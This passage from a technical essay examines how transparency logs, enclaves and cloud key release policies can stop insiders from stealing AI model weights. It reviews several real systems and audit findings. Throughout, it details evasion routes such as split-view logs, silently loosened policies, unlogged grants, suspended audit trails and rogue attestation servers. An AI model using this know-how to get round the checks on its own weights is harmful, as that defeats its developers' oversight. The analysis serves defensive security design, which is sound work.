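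Microsoft runs Signing Transparency on top of CCF. When a Microsoft team signs a release, it submits the signature to the service, which checks inside the enclave whether the team may publish under that name. If so, the service adds an entry and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that anyone can verify offline. The service is generally available, but Microsoft currently limits verification to four of its own products, including the attestation service and the key service that Azure customers use for enclaves. The security firm IOActive tested Signing Transparency from April to June 2025. Its report, *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025), describes strong security and one medium-risk issue, which was resolved during the assessment. It adds that some assurances depend on the hardware, the system's secrets and its users.

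Microsoft names two ways the log could still split. An attacker who breaks the enclave hardware can sign divergent logs. And because CCF has a procedure for rebuilding a log after most of its machines fail, a malicious operator could stage a failure and rebuild from an earlier point. In the example, the new log would contain only entries 1 to 6, without the engineer's program. The rebuilt log has a new public key, so Microsoft advises readers to check, whenever the key changes, that every receipt they have from the old log is still valid in the new one. The key service could notice the loss if it keeps its receipt for entry 7.

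*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping copies of the log in enclaves from different manufacturers to reduce dependence on a single chip design. A reader queries each enclave and checks that the answers match. Because there are only a few manufacturers, this adds only a few independent copies.

Microsoft's receipts follow a standard called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its architecture is now a Proposed Standard of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) calls a split view equivocation, and allows services to prevent it with trusted hardware, consensus among machines, cryptographic evidence, or a combination. It identifies each log service by a public key and requires relying parties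 to know that key. Some companion documents are less advanced, including the common programming interface, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which was still a draft in May 2026.

### Two genuine logs with the same measurement

A measurement doesn't cover the data a program holds after it starts. The accomplice can start two copies of the genuine log software in two genuine enclaves and send the engineer's entry to only one. The key service connects to the copy with the entry, and the reviewers connect to the other. Both copies attest correctly and only append entries.

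Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, deal with this problem in a system called CORDE. They designed it to protect the users of an AI service. When an AI agent inside an enclave has to send a user's data outside, for example in a web search, CORDE first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read. A dishonest provider could record these disclosures in one log and show the user another. CORDE prevents this by tying the service to one particular log:

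1. When the log starts for the first time, it generates a public and a private key inside its enclave. The private key never leaves the log service, and every answer from the log has a signature that leads back to it.
2. Each copy of the AI service starts with a fixed log measurement and a fixed log public key. It connects only to a log that matches both, and tells anyone who asks which ones they are.
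3. Before sending data, the user verifies the AI service's attestation and checks that it reports the expected log key.
4. When the user later reads the log, they check the signatures with the same key.

For model weights, the key service takes the place of the AI service, and the reviewers take the place of the user. The second copy of the log software has a different key, so the reviewers would see that the key service is not using their log.

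Shiina and colleagues measured how much time the log adds by running 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps. Tasks took 154.34 seconds on average with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. The increase is small partly because the model takes so long to run. For a key service, the relevant figure is the time per entry, about 43 milliseconds. The log ran on three CCF machines and handled up to about 880 entries a second, far more than a developer adding a hundred entries a year would need.

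CORDE assumes that nobody can copy or rewind the running state of the log's enclave. If the log crashes beyond recovery, its replacement has a new key, and a reader who expects the old one gets an error. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider won't attempt an attack that causes visible errors, because it wants to keep its users' trust. That may not deter a thief who needs to steal the weights only once. They leave open how users learn the right public key, but suggest publishing it in a separate transparency log. That log could also have a split view, but it would need to carry only one short value that rarely changes, which is easy to show to witnesses or print in several places.

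### Insiders on both sides

An engineer at the developer who approves a program would need an employee of the log operator to split the log, unless the developer runs its own log, in which case one administrator may be able to do both. The developer's leadership wouldn't need a split view to leak the weights, since the company had them before encrypting them. The main risk is collusion between someone who can split the log and someone on the developer's staff, in the worst case an administrator of the key service.

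| Remedy | An insider at the log operator | The same insider, with an administrator of the key service |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Succeeds in the theft, but readers find out if the key service sent its checkpoint first | Can stop the key service from sending it |
| Witnesses, four of five | Needs three dishonest witnesses | Can replace the key service's list of witnesses |
| Log run by another company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
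| Log in enclaves, bound by its public key | Has to break or rewind the enclaves | Can bind the key service to another log |
| Public blockchain | Has to feed the key service a false or outdated chain | Can make the key service follow a different publisher |

In most rows the administrator defeats the remedy by changing a setting in the key service, without touching the log. For example, an administrator who can edit the list of witnesses can add five new ones running on a laptop. The settings that determine which log and witnesses to trust therefore need at least as much protection as the list of approved measurements. As with that list, the developer can build them into the key service's code, so that changing them requires a new release. CORDE instead supplies the log's public key from outside when the service starts, and relies on readers to query the running service to find out which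 log it uses.

Asking one copy of the key service is not enough, because an administrator could start a second copy that uses their own log. The second copy would help them steal the weights only if it could get the key to them, and CORDE's log releases the keys it holds only to services bound to that log.

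## Refusing keys and data to software that is not in the log

If the developer only asks its staff to record each release, an engineer who knows that colleagues read the log can start the fourth program without recording it. The first premise therefore requires software that checks for proof of a log entry before it releases a secret.

Google's log for Pixel phones only records releases, whereas Chrome rejects a certificate without evidence that a log has accepted it. Meta's design for an AI service in WhatsApp allowed either approach. Any attempt to change the service's confidentiality guarantee had to make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". A system that fails closed refuses whenever a check does not succeed. For model weights, only failing closed prevents theft, because by the time anyone discovers the theft, the engineer stealing them already has the key.

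To fail closed, a relying party has to establish three things before it hands over anything:

1. The attestation is genuine and current.
2. The log contains the measurement in that attestation.
3. The log is the one the relying party is supposed to use.

Apple and Meta already run this check at large scale to protect users' prompts, with the user's device as the relying party.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

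Private Cloud Compute runs the AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, a request works like this:

1. The device asks for servers, and a load balancer returns a few that are likely to be free.
2. The device checks the servers' attestations and compares the attested measurements with the releases in a public, append-only log.
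3. The device encrypts the request's key to the public keys of the servers that match. No other server can read the request.

Apple logs the measurements of all code that runs on these servers. It can do so because the servers run only code from a list that Apple has signed. An isolated security component in Apple's own processor loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Without that restriction, a logged program could fetch and run one that isn't in the log.

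Apple also promises to publish the software behind every entry, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables, within 90 days of the entry or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The device checks only that the entry exists, so for up to 90 days it can trust a release that outsiders can see in the log only as a hash.

Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, in a virtual environment that Apple provides, but most of it is compiled code that nobody outside Apple can rebuild from source. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the part that runs on users' devices and found that it does use the protocol Apple describes. They also tested the servers by altering the tokens that devices use to show they may make requests. Apple's published source code includes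 a check of each token's signature, but the servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so the check seems to be switched off. These tokens limit abuse of the service and have no connection with the log, but a log check could also be switched off. Testers therefore have to send the system something it should refuse, because reading the source code is not enough to establish that a check is running.

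A logged release can also have unintended flaws. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) describes one that an outside researcher found.

#### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to servers in Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only ledger, which lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet.

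Apple needs this ledger because an attestation shows that a genuine chip signed it, but not where the chip is or who has had access to it. An attacker who extracts one chip's signing key can sign an attestation for any measurement, including one in the software log. The device would then find a matching entry and send its request to a server that runs different software. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases the attestation on at least two roots of trust (hardware used to verify a machine's software) from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat each of them.

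Apple includes the host machine's software, which runs outside the enclave, among the components it has to make transparent. Google and Apple engineered an open-source version of that software for this purpose, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple keeps control of which software its devices trust, and said the protections would gradually reach their full extent over a summer preview period.

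### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's service summarises messages and suggests replies. Meta runs the enclaves, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how the app checks an enclave:

1. The app sends a random value with its request to connect.
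2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. It obtains an attestation that covers the public key, the random value and a bundle of transparency proofs, one for each piece of software or data it has loaded.
3. The app verifies the attestation using the root key of AMD, the processor's manufacturer. It verifies the transparency proofs using Cloudflare's public key. Both keys are written into the app.
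4. The app checks that each proof comes from the right series of entries, has not expired, and does not concern an item on a list of revoked releases.
5. If any check fails, the app closes the connection without sending any messages.

The first enclave, called the orchestrator, then does the same kind of check on the enclaves that run the models before passing them the messages. In this second check, the orchestrator is the relying party, as the hypothetical developer's key service would be.

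When Meta releases a new version, it archives the software for researchers, submits the digest to Cloudflare, and receives a signature, called the transparency proof, that it stores next to the software. Unlike an inclusion proof, this signature establishes only that Cloudflare said it logged the digest. Meta usually gives researchers the software as part of the release. If the software contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced, researchers typically get it within 90 days. Models and system prompts stay private, although their digests are in the log.

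Cloudflare's log therefore already contains digests of model weights. The digests let the enclave confirm that it has loaded the model Meta declared, but they do not prevent anyone from copying that model.

### Private AI Compute, Project Oak and Tinfoil

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs on the company's own AI chips. Phones connect to it using remote attestation and encrypted channels, according to MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025).

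Project Oak, Google's open-source software for enclaves, uses signed endorsements of each program, and a client can require these to be in Sigstore's public log, Rekor. Tinfoil, a start-up that sells private inference, publishes the measurement of each enclave image through Sigstore, and its client software compares the running enclave's measurement with the published one.

Anyone can add entries to Rekor, which creates a problem that Apple's log doesn't have. The engineer could log the fourth program there under a private account and obtain a valid inclusion proof, so a client that uses a shared log has to check who signed the entry as well as whether it exists.

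### How WhatsApp's checks failed

Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways around these protections. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, of which eight were rated high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. By the end of May, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all low-severity or informational.

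The review is the best evidence of how a log check fails in practice, because the consultants had the source code and access to the running machines, and they considered Meta's own engineers among the possible attackers. They did not examine Cloudflare's software or attempt physical attacks. NCC Group, another security firm, reviewed the message summaries separately (*Public Report*, 2025).

Six of the findings concern the log. Meta fixed three of them, and for those three the review describes the changes but includes no reply from the company.

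Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and each proof includes a namespace that identifies the log it came from. WhatsApp's apps and enclaves verified Cloudflare's signature but ignored the namespace, so they also accepted proofs from test logs that nobody monitored and that had few access controls. Hess and colleagues rated this as high severity, and Meta resolved it by giving the apps a list of trusted namespaces. They also recommended that an app accept only the type of enclave it wants to reach, which it now does, according to the current white paper.

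The apps accepted a proof of any age. If researchers found a flaw in an old enclave image and Meta replaced it, an insider could have run the old one again, because it was still in the log. Meta introduced expiry dates, set at three weeks for enclave images. Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours as a long-term goal. Meta also publishes a list of revoked releases every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours.

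In the enclave, one program verified the proofs for models and prompts, and another ran the service. Meta had configured the verifier to run first, but had not made the service depend on the verifier succeeding. When the reviewers altered one of the files, the verifier reported an error but the service started anyway. Meta added the dependency, and a test then confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

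Meta calculated the logged digests for models and prompts from the contents of the files, without their names or folders, so two sets of files that the enclave would interpret differently could have the same digest. Meta replied that these private files cannot bring unmeasured code into the enclave, and that its code reviews and access controls make an attack harder while it considers longer-term measures. The review's opening summary counts this finding as resolved, but the detailed results at the end list it as unresolved.

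**Images that nobody could rebuild.** Engineers had compiled part of the startup software by hand and stored it on an internal server. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security engineers would be highly unlikely to find. The log would have contained the measurement of that code in an ordinary-looking entry. Meta responded with automated builds that record where each component came from, and said it was working towards builds that outsiders can reproduce. The reviewers rated the finding high severity and consider it partly resolved. They also recommended that two people from independent teams approve each new digest, one to answer for the change and one to confirm that the digest came from the automated build. The invented developer's engineer would then need an accomplice to log the fourth program.

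Cloudflare signs and dates each new state of the log, called an epoch, but the review found nothing in an epoch that commits to earlier ones. Two readers who agree on the latest epoch may therefore have seen different earlier ones, and they have to compare every epoch to find out. Hess and colleagues recommended including the previous digest in each new one and, in the longer term, using a Merkle tree. Meta replied that an attacker would need both companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not rely on trust in a third party. The finding remained unresolved, and the October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log without a Merkle tree.

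#### Passing the log check with a logged measurement

The other six high-severity findings do not involve the log, but any of them could have made it irrelevant. In two cases, the enclave loaded data that its measurement did not cover. One involved configuration settings, and the other involved tables that describe the machine's hardware. A host could have used either to make an enclave with a correct, logged measurement behave differently. Meta now restricts the settings to harmless values and has the startup software check the tables against a digest included in the measurement.

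In three more cases the checks on attestations were too weak. Attestations did not include a fresh random value, the app relied on the processor's own report of its security updates, and nothing verified the graphics processors' attestations. Meta fixed all three. In the last case, the app would accept any genuine AMD processor, including one outside Meta's data centres, which is the problem that Apple's hardware ledger addresses. Meta now records the identities of its processors and publishes them in a Cloudflare log. The reviewers consider this a partial solution because outsiders can't confirm that the listed chips are intact.

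Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the problems to gaps in implementation rather than flaws in the idea of enclaves, and predicts that other systems will repeat them. Testing what happens when a component misbehaves would have revealed many of them. The hypothetical developer should expect similar faults in its first version of a log check, even if its engineers are competent and honest.

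### When the developer runs the only checker

Millions of phones check that enclave software is in the log before sending it users' prompts. For model weights, the key service has to make that check before releasing the keys. The code could be nearly identical, but the insiders the check is supposed to stop may be able to change the key service's copy.

| | Users' devices | The developer's key service |
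|---|---|---|
| Who writes the check | The company that runs the enclaves | The developer |
| Who holds copies of it | Millions of users, including researchers who can take it apart | The developer's own staff |
| How an insider would remove it | By shipping an altered app or operating system to users | By altering one service, possibly for a few minutes |
| What one wrong acceptance exposes | The requests that reach one server | The whole model |
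| When the check runs | At every connection | When an enclave starts and asks for the key |

Apple and Meta write both the phone and server software, so a user who relies on the log is still trusting the company. But outsiders have the phone software and can examine it, and Dittmar and colleagues could reverse-engineer Apple's without asking the company. An insider who removed the log check from a new version of WhatsApp would leave evidence on every phone that installed that version.

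Expiry and revocation can do only so much to protect weights, as the last row of the table shows. Once a WhatsApp app learns that a release has been revoked, it won't connect to that release again, so users' later messages are safe. The key service can also refuse a revoked program the next time it starts, but it can't take back a key it has already released. If one successful start is enough to steal the weights, preventing the theft depends on the service's first decision about whether to release the key.

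If the developer adds a log check to an ordinary key service, the check stops the engineer in the example, who can submit programs but has no control over the service, but an administrator of the service can still delete the check or read the key from the server's memory. Three further conditions must hold for the check to stop the administrator too.

#### The key has to stay where the check runs

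The key and the log check have to be in the same protected place, so that nobody can get the key without passing the check. The developer can run the key service in a separate enclave or use a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. The HSM has to verify the log proof itself, which requires an HSM model that can run custom code, or release the key only to an enclave that verifies the proof. If the HSM releases the key whenever a particular server requests it, an administrator of that server can request it too.

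The enclave's measurement has to cover everything that affects the decision. A key service that reads its settings from a file supplied by the host has the same flaw that let WhatsApp's enclaves load unmeasured configuration. The service also needs a clock that the host can't set back, or expired proofs will become valid again. Meta uses a time counter in the processor that the host can't influence, and sets it from an authenticated time source when the enclave starts.

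A small program is easier to get right. In the Google Cloud version of its system, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that outside input does not reach. The developer's key service can't be quite as isolated because it has to read attestations and proofs, but it needs to read little else.

#### The log's public key has to be part of the code

The developer has to build the log's key and the list of witnesses into the key service, as Meta does with Cloudflare's key in WhatsApp's apps. Otherwise, an administrator can point the service at a private log. The namespace has to be built in too, as the test-log finding shows. Developers often try out new enclave programs, so they will want a test log with loose rules, and the key service that protects the real weights must reject every proof from it.

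Some settings, such as the oldest firmware version the service will accept, have to be adjustable while it runs. Meta's orchestrator applies the stricter limit when its own differs from the app's, and it trusts a log's key only if the app does too. A key service could likewise accept outside settings that tighten its rules and ignore any that loosen them. An administrator could then use the settings to block a release, but not to allow one that the rules would otherwise reject.

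If a key service has only one log's key built in, it can't approve any new program once that log closes, as Let's Encrypt's older logs did, or once the log's operator has to replace the key. The service can't even approve a new version of itself that trusts a different log. The developer can avoid this by naming a successor log in the code from the start. The successor needs the same witnesses and monitoring as the first log, or an insider will use it to avoid scrutiny.

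#### Each version of the key service has to check the next

The developer will have to update the key service at some point, and whoever writes the update could leave out the check. The running version can prevent an unlogged update by treating its replacement like any other program that asks for the key:

1. Engineers build version 2 and enter its measurement in the log.
2. Version 2 starts in an enclave and sends version 1 its attestation and an inclusion proof.
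3. Version 1 verifies both and passes on the key, encrypted to version 2's public key.
4. Version 2 later does the same for version 3.

If version 1 of the key service is in the log and every version gives the key only to software in the log, no version can hold the key without an entry. But version 2 could contain a hidden exception that gives the key to anyone with a certain password. Version 2 would be in the log, so version 1 would correctly give it the key, but the thefts that followed would leave no entries. A malicious inference program needs its own entry for each theft, whereas a malicious key service needs only one. Reviewers should therefore read the key service's releases more carefully than any others. There may be only a few such releases a year if the program is small and rarely changes.

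The program that creates the key, encrypts the weights and gives the key to version 1 must also check version 1's attestation and log entry. If that program runs on an ordinary server, an administrator there can copy the key before version 1 receives it.

Recovery from failures creates another gap. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a power cut that takes down every copy of the key service would also destroy the key, and possibly the only usable copy of the weights. A developer would probably keep a backup, for example by splitting the key among seven senior people so that any five can reconstruct it. Those five could also reconstruct it on a laptop without making a log entry. The first premise would hold only as long as no five of them collude and no thief steals five shares.

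#### Testing the refusal and adding an outside checker

The developer can test the key service regularly by having an unlogged program ask for a key. The test should use a second key, which is released under the same rules but protects a worthless file, so that a failure doesn't expose the weights. Other test programs can present an expired proof, a proof from the test log, and a genuine proof for a different measurement. An alarm should go off if any of these programs gets a key. The developer has to test every running copy of the service, since an insider might have altered only one.

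Even so, the developer's staff would write, run and test the only checker. The developer could regain some of the independence that users' phones provide by splitting the key between two services, one of them run by another company. It would give the first service a random string as long as the key, and the second service the bitwise XOR of that string and the key. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but an enclave that receives both can recover it. Each service would check the attestation and the log independently, so an insider would have to defeat the check at both companies. However, an outage at either company would prevent new enclaves from starting.

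Neither service can detect a stolen chip key from the software log, so both also need a list of the processors they accept. The developer's list can be shorter and more reliable than Meta's because it only has to cover the machines that run the developer's own models. But the list changes whenever a server fails or a new one arrives, which is too often to release a new version of the key service each time. It therefore belongs in the key release policy, and anyone who can edit that policy can add a processor as easily as a measurement.

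## Logging changes to the key release policy

An administrator of the key service can get the weights without changing any program, by editing the policy that decides which enclaves receive the key. A log of software releases does not record this edit. Suppose the key service refuses any measurement that is not in the log, and its policy also requires debugging to be off. The administrator deletes the debugging condition and starts the current release with debugging on. The measurement is unchanged and already in the log, so the key service releases the key, and the administrator reads it from the enclave's memory.

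For this reason the first premise covers the policy as well as the programs.

### What a policy contains

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a key release policy is a short structured text. The invented developer's three approved programs might appear like this in a simplified version of the language that Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines:

```
anyOf:
  authority: https://developer.attest.example
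  allOf:
    processor         equals  genuine AMD
    machine status    equals  compliant
    anyOf:
      program hash    equals  <current release>
      program hash    equals  <previous release>
      program hash    equals  <second server type>
```

The `authority` is the attestation service whose signed tokens the policy accepts. A claim is one fact about the enclave in such a token. `allOf` requires all of its conditions to hold, and `anyOf` requires at least one. Here the enclave must run on a genuine AMD processor in a machine that Microsoft considers compliant, and it must match one of three hashes, each of which covers a set of programs and their configuration. A condition fails if the token lacks the claim it checks.

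A policy does not have to name a program. Microsoft's tutorial for confidential virtual machines uses a policy with only the hardware and compliance conditions, which any compliant virtual machine on Azure satisfies. Requesting the key also requires a separate permission, which the tutorial gives to a single virtual machine. Whoever can grant that permission can give another compliant virtual machine access to the key without changing the policy.

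AWS puts the attestation rule inside its general permissions system. A key policy is a list of statements, each of which lets somebody perform certain operations with the key. A statement can carry a condition, and AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes those that compare measurements from an enclave's attestation. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, one measurement covers the whole enclave image, others cover the operating system's kernel or the application, and one covers only the certificate that signed the image. AWS recommends combining the certificate measurement with the role of the host machine "for the best flexibility", but a policy written that way does not name a specific program.

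The condition also applies only to the policy statement that contains it. If nobody supplies a key policy, AWS creates one that gives the account owning the key full access, including decryption. Prowler, a security scanner for cloud accounts, has a check called *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* that reports a high-severity problem when any statement allows decryption without an attestation condition, because anyone with that permission can then use the key without an enclave. A reviewer has to read the whole AWS policy, because one correct enclave statement doesn't show that the others require attestation.

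Google's enclave service, Confidential Space, checks a similar list of conditions, including the program's digest, the keys that signed it, and whether debugging is off. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the full list. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* gives an example in which a model's owner uses such a policy to protect the model from the company that runs the machines. Google Cloud recommends requiring its own operating system image to have the label "STABLE", which Google gives for about six months and can withdraw early if somebody finds a critical flaw. The set of images that the policy accepts therefore changes without any edit by the developer, and a log of the developer's edits will not contain those changes.

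### Edits that expose the key

An attacker who can change the rule has more options than adding a line to a list.

| Edit | What the attacker can do afterwards | Does the policy text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a measurement | Start the program it identifies | Yes |
| Accept any code from a signer | Start anything the signer signs, now or later | Yes, once |
| Trust another attestation authority | Have that authority vouch for any machine | Yes |
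| Remove a condition, such as debugging off | Read the memory of an approved program | Yes |
| Grant somebody rights over the key | Use the key directly, or edit the policy later | No |
| Copy the key | Put the copy under a looser rule | No, the original stays as it was |

**Signers.** Google says signatures are convenient because the data owner no longer has to edit the policy for every new image, and argues that security does not suffer because the owner still chooses whom to trust. That is reasonable in Google's example, where a bank audits another company's program and signs it itself. At the hypothetical developer, the signing key might sit on a build server that engineers use every week. The policy log would then contain one entry for the switch to signatures and none for the programs approved afterward, so the developer would again rely entirely on its log of releases.

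**Attestation authorities.** Microsoft's grammar page says Azure may accept tokens from any attestation server that follows the expected format and uses a DigiCert certificate. If so, an attacker could add a second `authority` block with the address of a server they control. That server could issue a token with the claims the policy requires and a public key the attacker chose, and Azure would encrypt the weights' key to that public key without any enclave being involved. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* contradicts this, saying that Azure releases keys only for tokens from Microsoft's own attestation service. The developer should test which is true. A second `authority` block would not look unusual, because one of Microsoft's examples lists two, for different regions.

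**Missing conditions.** When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Confidential Space, it found that if a customer forgets to require a production image, a program running on the debug image may gain access to the customer's resources on AWS. Google's documentation includes this requirement, but NCC Group doubted that every reader would understand its importance. An attacker who removes the condition from the policy can plausibly claim to have forgotten it.

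AWS describes grants as a way to add permissions "without changing the key policy", so a log that contains only policy edits will omit them. The log has to cover every operation that changes who can use the key, and the developer needs a complete list of those operations from its cloud provider.

**Copies.** Azure lets an administrator back up a key and restore it into another vault. According to Microsoft's *KeyClient Class*, both vaults must be in the same subscription and region of the world, and only Azure can read the backup. But the copy has its own administrators, and if its policy is editable, they can loosen it without changing the original's policy or edit history. AWS has an operation that decrypts a small piece of data under one key and encrypts it again under another. The attestation conditions don't cover this operation. If the weights' key is stored encrypted under an AWS key,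 somebody with permission for the operation could re-encrypt it under an AWS key of their own.

### Freezing the policy

The simplest way to deal with policy edits is to forbid them. Azure's release policies are editable by default, and changing one requires the `keys/update` permission. An administrator can mark a policy as immutable, and according to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, nobody can change it after that.

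If an immutable policy lists exact measurements, the developer can't approve a new release under that key. The developer has to create a new key and policy for each of its fifty or so releases a year, and since whoever creates a key chooses its policy, this amounts to the power to edit the old one. The developer also can't remove a release with a security flaw. It can only disable the key, which stops the good releases too. If an immutable policy names a signer instead, the developer can keep approving releases under the same key, because the signer makes that decision. However, the developer still can't remove a flawed release, because the old signature stays valid.

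Freezing the policy makes more sense for the key service, which the developer rarely updates. Azure could hold a copy of the key to the weights under an immutable policy that accepts only the measurement of the key service's first version. Each later version would get the key from its predecessor after a log check. If a power cut took down every running copy, the developer could restart the first version, which would fetch the key from Azure and pass it on. This is a better backup than key shares held by seven senior staff, because no group of employees could rebuild the key on a laptop. However, a flaw in the first version would stay exploitable for as long as the frozen policy existed.

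### Ordinary cloud audit logs

A developer that needs an editable policy can start with the audit log that its cloud provider already keeps. When somebody replaces a key policy on AWS, CloudTrail records the person's user name, the time, the network address, the key and the complete new policy, as the example in AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* (2026) shows. CloudTrail also records an enclave's measurements when the enclave uses the key. If the engineer's program obtained the weights' key this way, its measurement would remain in the log after somebody deleted it from the policy.

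An administrator can keep some of these changes out of CloudTrail's long-term records by using a single command, StopLogging, to suspend the trail that delivers them. CloudTrail's separate Event history is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the customer's trail settings. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes that history as an immutable record of the past 90 days of management events in one region. The prospect of exposure is supposed to deter the engineer even if nobody reads the log until months later, so 90 days may be too short.

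The developer can protect the log better by running the trail from a separate management account. By default, AWS gives the other accounts in an organisation no access to the trail's log files, so the key's administrators could not read or delete the record of their own edits without an accomplice in the management account.

Someone still has to read the records. Elastic, which sells log search software, publishes an alert rule called *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* that fires whenever a person successfully replaces a key policy. Security and platform teams make such changes legitimately, so Elastic advises comparing the old and new text and checking for a matching ticket. The rule looks for only the PutKeyPolicy operation, so it would not fire when an attacker creates a grant.

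Audit logs of this kind have two limits that better settings can't fix. First, only the developer and the cloud provider can see them, and a customer can't prove to a third party that the provider's record is complete. Second, AWS's key service applies a new policy whether or not any trail is running, so the record helps with investigating a theft but doesn't delay it.

### Key services that log their own policy

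A key service can refuse to apply a policy change until the change is in the log. Microsoft designed one for its confidential inferencing service, which protects users' prompts. As Russinovich (2024) explains in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, it works like this:

1. The key service runs in an enclave and generates a pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. Administrators may change the key release policy, for instance after a security fix, and the service records every change in a ledger that outside auditors can copy and check.
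3. A user's software asks for the public key. Along with it comes an attestation, plus receipts showing that the key belongs to this key service and to the current policy. The software checks these before it encrypts a prompt.
4. A machine that wants the private key has to present its attestation, and receipts proving that its system image and its rules for running programs are in the ledger.

Russinovich was describing plans. The slides *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still list confidential inferencing with the speech recognition model Whisper as a preview.

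The design protects prompts better than it would protect weights. A user's software decides whether to accept the policy for each key, and it can stop sending prompts if the policy looks wrong. The developer, however, encrypts its weights only once. The key service then applies whatever policy is current to the key that already protects them, and no outside party can refuse that policy. If the service fails to check its own ledger, nobody else will catch the omission in time.

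Google's confidential federated analytics, used to find new words that people type on Android phones, ties the policy to the data instead. Each upload carries the hash of an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the upload. A ledger in an enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs, and Google publishes the access policies in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. A developer could store a policy hash with its encrypted weights in the same way. But weights stay in use through dozens of releases, unlike an upload of typed words, which is short-lived and has one purpose. The developer would therefore soon need a rule for replacing the hash, and that rule would itself be a policy that someone could edit.

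#### Approval by smart contract

dstack, an open-source system for running programs in enclaves, keeps the list of approved programs on a public blockchain. Each application has a smart contract, a small program that the blockchain's computers execute, and the contract holds the hashes of the configurations that may run. When an enclave asks for its keys, dstack's key service, itself in an enclave, verifies the attestation and asks the contract whether that configuration is on the list. To approve the fourth program, the engineer would have to get the contract's owner to sign a transaction. Anyone in the world could see it, and removing the hash an hour later would take a second public transaction.

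Keeping the key release policy in a smart contract removes the gap between editing and logging, because each edit is recorded as a log entry. The contract can also enforce the rule for approving changes. Its owner can be another contract that requires signatures from, say, three of five people, or the owner can permanently disable changes. The weak points are whoever holds the owner's signing keys and the connection between the key service and the blockchain, which an untrusted host can interfere with.

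#### The Weight Custody Manifest

The standard that comes closest to the invented developer's problem is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for model builders whose customers run the models on their own machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

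The manifest identifies a set of weights and includes a policy listing the accepted measurements. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, describes a trial run in which the key service released a key for the approved measurement, then refused to release one for a modified measurement because it was not in the accepted set. The run used an ordinary computer, simulated attestations and a placeholder key. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also carried out the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

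If a policy change needs signatures from two companies, an insider at one would need an accomplice at the other. If the developer runs its own key service, both signatures come from the same company, and the protection is only ordinary two-person approval. Signatures also don't establish which manifest is in force, since an old and a new one can both have valid signatures. The key service therefore fixes, or pins, the identity of one manifest in advance. Siddique stresses that a requester can't substitute its own policy merely because that policy has valid signatures. But anyone who can change the pin can change the policy, so a developer worried about its own staff needs the log to contain every change of the pin.

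The standard also requires a running program to renew its authorisation regularly, and to erase the key and stop serving if it can't. A legitimate program with a newly discovered flaw would comply, but the engineer's program would already have sent the key elsewhere.

#### CORDE's key release rule

CORDE combines the log and the key service. It keeps users' conversations encrypted in ordinary storage and the key in the log service, so that one inference server can continue a conversation that another began. In Shiina and colleagues' design, the log service releases the key only to a server that has the expected measurement and is bound to a log with the same public key as the log releasing the key. A server that records its disclosures in a different log therefore can't read any stored conversation.

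For model weights, the developer could apply this rule between copies of the key service. If an administrator started a second copy and connected it to a private log, that copy would run but would not have the key. The rule also requires no list of logs that someone could edit. However, CORDE receives the expected measurement as an input at startup and keeps it until it stops, so restarting the service with a different value changes the policy. A developer that uses this design has to include these startup values in what the existing copies check before they share the key.

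### The entry for the fourth measurement

In the invented developer's log, entry 7 is the release of the engineer's program and entry 8 is the policy edit that adds its measurement. Entry 8 could look like this, with shortened digests:

```
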